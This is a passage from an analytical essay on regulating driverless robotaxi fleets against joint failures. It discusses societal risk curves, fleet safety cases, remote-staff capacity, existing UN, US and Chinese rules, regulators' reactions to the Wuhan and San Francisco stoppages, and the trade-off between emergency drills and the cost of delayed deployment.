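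With a = 1, the two fleets are equally far over the limit. With a = 2, the fleet that kills 1,000 people at once is much further over it. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy Risktec, explains that a steep line favors designs with less potential for large disasters, but regulators use widely different lines. HSE's guidance for chemical sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, tells assessors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

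Neither fleet would pass. Human drivers would also fail, since tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. HSE meant its line for a single site, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate. A national fleet would need its own line, which might start at the human death rate for single deaths and then fall steeply. The steepness is a political choice, because it depends on how much worse people consider one disaster than many small accidents.

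HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a middle region below the limit, where a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A robotaxi company in that region would have to justify relying on one server for all its cars if a second server were cheap.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one accident. The mass braking in the thought experiment led to roughly 50,000 collisions across the United States. At the crash rates Kalra and Paddock used, about one death per 174 reported crashes, that would mean about 290 deaths. Police would file the collisions as thousands of separate accidents, so the curve would show no disaster unless the regulator counted all collisions from one cause as one event.

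With a = 1, the limit for such an event is about once in 29,000 years. By the rule of three, it would take about 87,000 years without such an event to show that the limit is met, so the evidence would have to come from the design and from deliberate tests.

### What a safety case for a fleet would contain

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a fleet, it would list the common causes of failure that the company knows about and give evidence for each. It would also set limits on how many cars may stop at once and name the events that halt the fleet's growth. A company with 1,000 driverless cars in one city might write:

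| Common cause | Evidence | Growth halts if |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in an update | A staged release with automatic fault reports | Two cars fail in the same way on the same day |
| Error in a date or map | Tests with the clock set forward, and a check of each map before release | The same error appears in every copy |
| Lost network or server | Outage records, and a drill that disconnects 150 empty cars | Any car stops in a traffic lane during a drill |
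| Overloaded remote staff | Request rates measured at dark traffic lights, and simulated requests | The fleet outgrows what the staff can handle in a surge |
| Cars blocking one another | Simulations with all 1,000 cars | More than 5% of the cars stand still for ten minutes |

The staffing condition comes from the queue formula. If cars drive for d minutes between requests and each request takes m minutes, s workers fall behind once the fleet exceeds s × (1 + d/m). Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty in February 2026. A company with that ratio would have to show that its cars drive for at least 42 minutes between one-minute requests, even in a blackout. If they drove for only 20 minutes between requests in a drill, the approval would allow only 21 cars per worker.

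A regulator could limit simultaneous losses with a frequency-number curve that counts stopped cars instead of deaths. It might allow a company to lose 10% or more of its cars at once no more than once in ten years, and half or more no more than once in 1,000 years. The undivided fleet that stops completely once a century would break the second limit. A fleet split into ten groups, with 5% of each group's failures coming from causes they all share, would meet both, because it would lose a group about every ten years and the whole fleet every 2,000. But the 5% was an assumption. A company could defend such a figure only by listing everything the groups share, and the regulator would have good reason to doubt that the list was complete.

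The limits and halting conditions are more valuable to the safety case than the list of causes, because they can also protect against causes nobody has thought of. Dividing the fleet into groups can limit the spread of a failure that the designers did not foresee, and halting growth does not require anyone to have predicted the cause.

Approving each company separately would still miss the causes of failure that companies share. Two robotaxi companies could each have a sound safety case but use the same mobile network, and if that network failed, a city could lose both fleets at once. Somebody would have to compare the companies' lists of dependencies, much as NERC now wants grid companies to collect the backup settings of every data center in their area.

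### What existing rules cover

None of the main rules sets a limit on how many cars may fail together. Several deal with one kind of common cause.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it address joint failure? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | In force, and binding for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Partly: attacks through shared servers |
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | In force, with the same EU date | Partly: control of updates, but no staged release |
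| UN rules on automated driving | One text adopted, one awaiting objections | Mostly the single vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Only as far as the developer takes it |
| US recall law | In force | Yes, for shared defects after someone finds them |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software ban from model year 2027 | Only for Chinese and Russian suppliers |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, and binding for new models from July 2027 | Mostly the single vehicle |

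Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a system for managing cyber risks. Its list of threats includes attacks that use the manufacturer's servers against cars and attacks that shut down servers the cars rely on. The cars lose the same service if a server fails because its disk is full, as Toyota's did in 2023, but the regulation covers failures without an attacker much less thoroughly.

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to identify which cars an update is meant for, check that it is compatible with them, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state. It does not require them to try the update on a small group first, so an update that installs correctly could still give ten million cars the same braking defect.

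According to an industry description of AI in cars, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a retrained system is a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled release under Regulation 156. The Netherlands has instead proposed overseeing AI through companies' internal processes, which would avoid a new approval for every model update. This would be faster, but regulators would depend more on those processes to catch a defect before it reached every car.

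UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The United States belongs to the treaty behind the first version, Global Technical Regulation 26, but does not have to write it into American law. The second, Regulation 185, was still a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

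*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft of the technical regulation. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, submit to audits, monitor their cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities. It contains no numerical targets. It also requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, but a car that stops in an intersection to wait for an answer from remote staff may well meet that requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance for the new rules uses a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark. That benchmark is sensible for one car, but it provides no measure of joint failure, because hundreds of careful human drivers do not stall in the same minute.

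The regulators know about part of this gap. In October 2026, Britain suggested that the next phase of the work might add requirements for what a car does when remote support fails to arrive. The group responsible was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Waymo plans to reach a fleet of 20,000 cars a year before that deadline.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, comes closest to describing the kind of safety case a fleet would need. It lists many hazards and types of evidence for developers to consider throughout a product's life. But it doesn't prescribe how safe the product must be, so a developer can follow it without setting a limit on simultaneous failures.

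American recall law deals with shared defects more directly. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a remedy for every affected vehicle. This is why Waymo's recalls covered its whole fleet even though only a few cars had malfunctioned. But the law applies only after a defect has been identified, and an overloaded support center is hard to describe as a defect in a car. Companies must also report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, but they don't have to report a hundred cars that stall without crashing.

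In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a connected-vehicle rule aimed at sabotage. From model year 2027 it bans certain communication and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia, and from model year 2030 it bans communication hardware with such links. This removes one way for a hostile government to reach millions of cars at once, but manufacturers can still all rely on the same American supplier.

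The United States had no federal safety law for automated vehicles in May 2026, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on remote assistance, safety cases and cooperation with emergency workers. The agency is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

China has gone further with binding rules. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) describes a standard that requires companies to manage safety over a vehicle's whole life and to carry out simulations, track tests and road trials before deployment. It applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028. When a level 4 car has a failure, it must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. This would help with cars like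 those that stopped in the middle of Wuhan's ring road, but the rule applies to each car separately.

### How regulators reacted to the stoppages

China's reported reaction to Wuhan was the broadest. In late April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had stopped issuing permits for driverless cars, which kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting trials or entering new cities. Three agencies had met with officials from cities with these cars and told local governments to review their own safety and improve monitoring, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources. The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the ministries did not respond.

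The freeze lasted about three months. Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, announced on July 21 that it had received permission to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Two days later, San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that authorizations were in force again. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

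A freeze on fleet growth addresses joint failure because it limits how many cars the next failure can stop. But this freeze applied to every company, including Pony.ai and WeRide, whose services were running normally. There is also no public sign that regulators made lifting it conditional on a repair. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan while the cause of the failure was still unpublished. FintecDaily describes the return as a cautious restart on simpler roads, away from the busy center.

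California investigated in public instead. The state's Public Utilities Commission obtained Waymo's figures on the blackout, and San Francisco held a hearing in March 2026. That August, the Commission let Waymo expand its service area. The state can also order a company to reduce its fleet. In August 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, to halve its fleet while the department investigated several incidents, including a collision with a fire truck (Los Angeles Times, *The robotaxi revolution is here*, 2023). That order was a response to how individual cars behaved, but the same power could be used to limit a fleet that is too large for its remote staff.

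A 2024 California law treats the fleet as a unit. Since July 1, 2026, it has allowed emergency officials to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them away. This is a good rule for a fire or a parade, but in a blackout it would help only if the company could still reach its cars and the cars could still move.

### Emergency drills and the cost of delay

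Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley (2026) propose in *Regulating Robotaxis* that regulators prepare for the next stoppage by requiring robotaxi companies, and companies that automate private cars, to take part in simulated emergencies. The planning they call for covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff, overstretched recovery crews and roads blocked by automated cars. A version of the paper appeared on October 14, 2025, about two months before the San Francisco blackout, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

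It also covers cities whose residents depend on robotaxis. If many households no longer own a car, a city may need its robotaxis for an evacuation, when a mass stoppage would do the most harm. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended emergency plans and a study of such evacuations.

Their best evidence is the blackout, which overloaded Waymo's remote staff much as the paper had warned could happen. A simulated surge of requests could have revealed the weakness beforehand. Some of the burden also fell on public emergency workers. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that they were having to move the cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance", as Gioino reports.

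The opposing argument is that delay leads to more deaths if automated cars crash less. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modeled, early release saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. They assumed that cars improve with use, counted deaths per mile, and left out failures across a whole fleet.

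Waymo's record now allows an estimate of the harm from delaying approval. If a regulator delayed the company's growth from 4,000 to 20,000 cars by three months, the fleet would drive 216 million fewer miles, at about 4,500 miles per car per month. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that people driving those miles instead would have about 670 more crashes with an injury, including about 43 with a serious injury or death. This estimate is probably too high, because robotaxis also drive empty and replace some bus trips, but the delay would still lead to more injuries.

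If 10 million driverless cars each drove an hour a day and prevented 80% of deaths, they would save about 800 lives a year. Mass stops that each killed 290 people would have to happen every four or five months to cancel that benefit. Nobody has shown that the cars prevent 80% of deaths, and the 290 deaths don't include people who would die because an ambulance could not get through. Even so, delaying the cars for years to prevent one rare mass stop would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

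In Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars*, Andrew Miller warns of regulatory capture, in which rules are used against a newcomer. Another participant, Fagan, observes that Arizona is willing to have fewer rules and rely on liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability works reasonably well for single crashes but less well for a joint failure, because a company that causes 50,000 collisions in a minute may go bankrupt before it can pay for them.

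These arguments are strong against a standard that nobody can meet, such as 87,000 years without a mass stop, but much weaker against what Smith and Wansley propose. A company can disconnect 150 empty cars in one morning and send simulated requests to its remote staff while the fleet carries passengers. Joint failures also cause delay. After about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, China reportedly kept every robotaxi company in the country from expanding for about three months.
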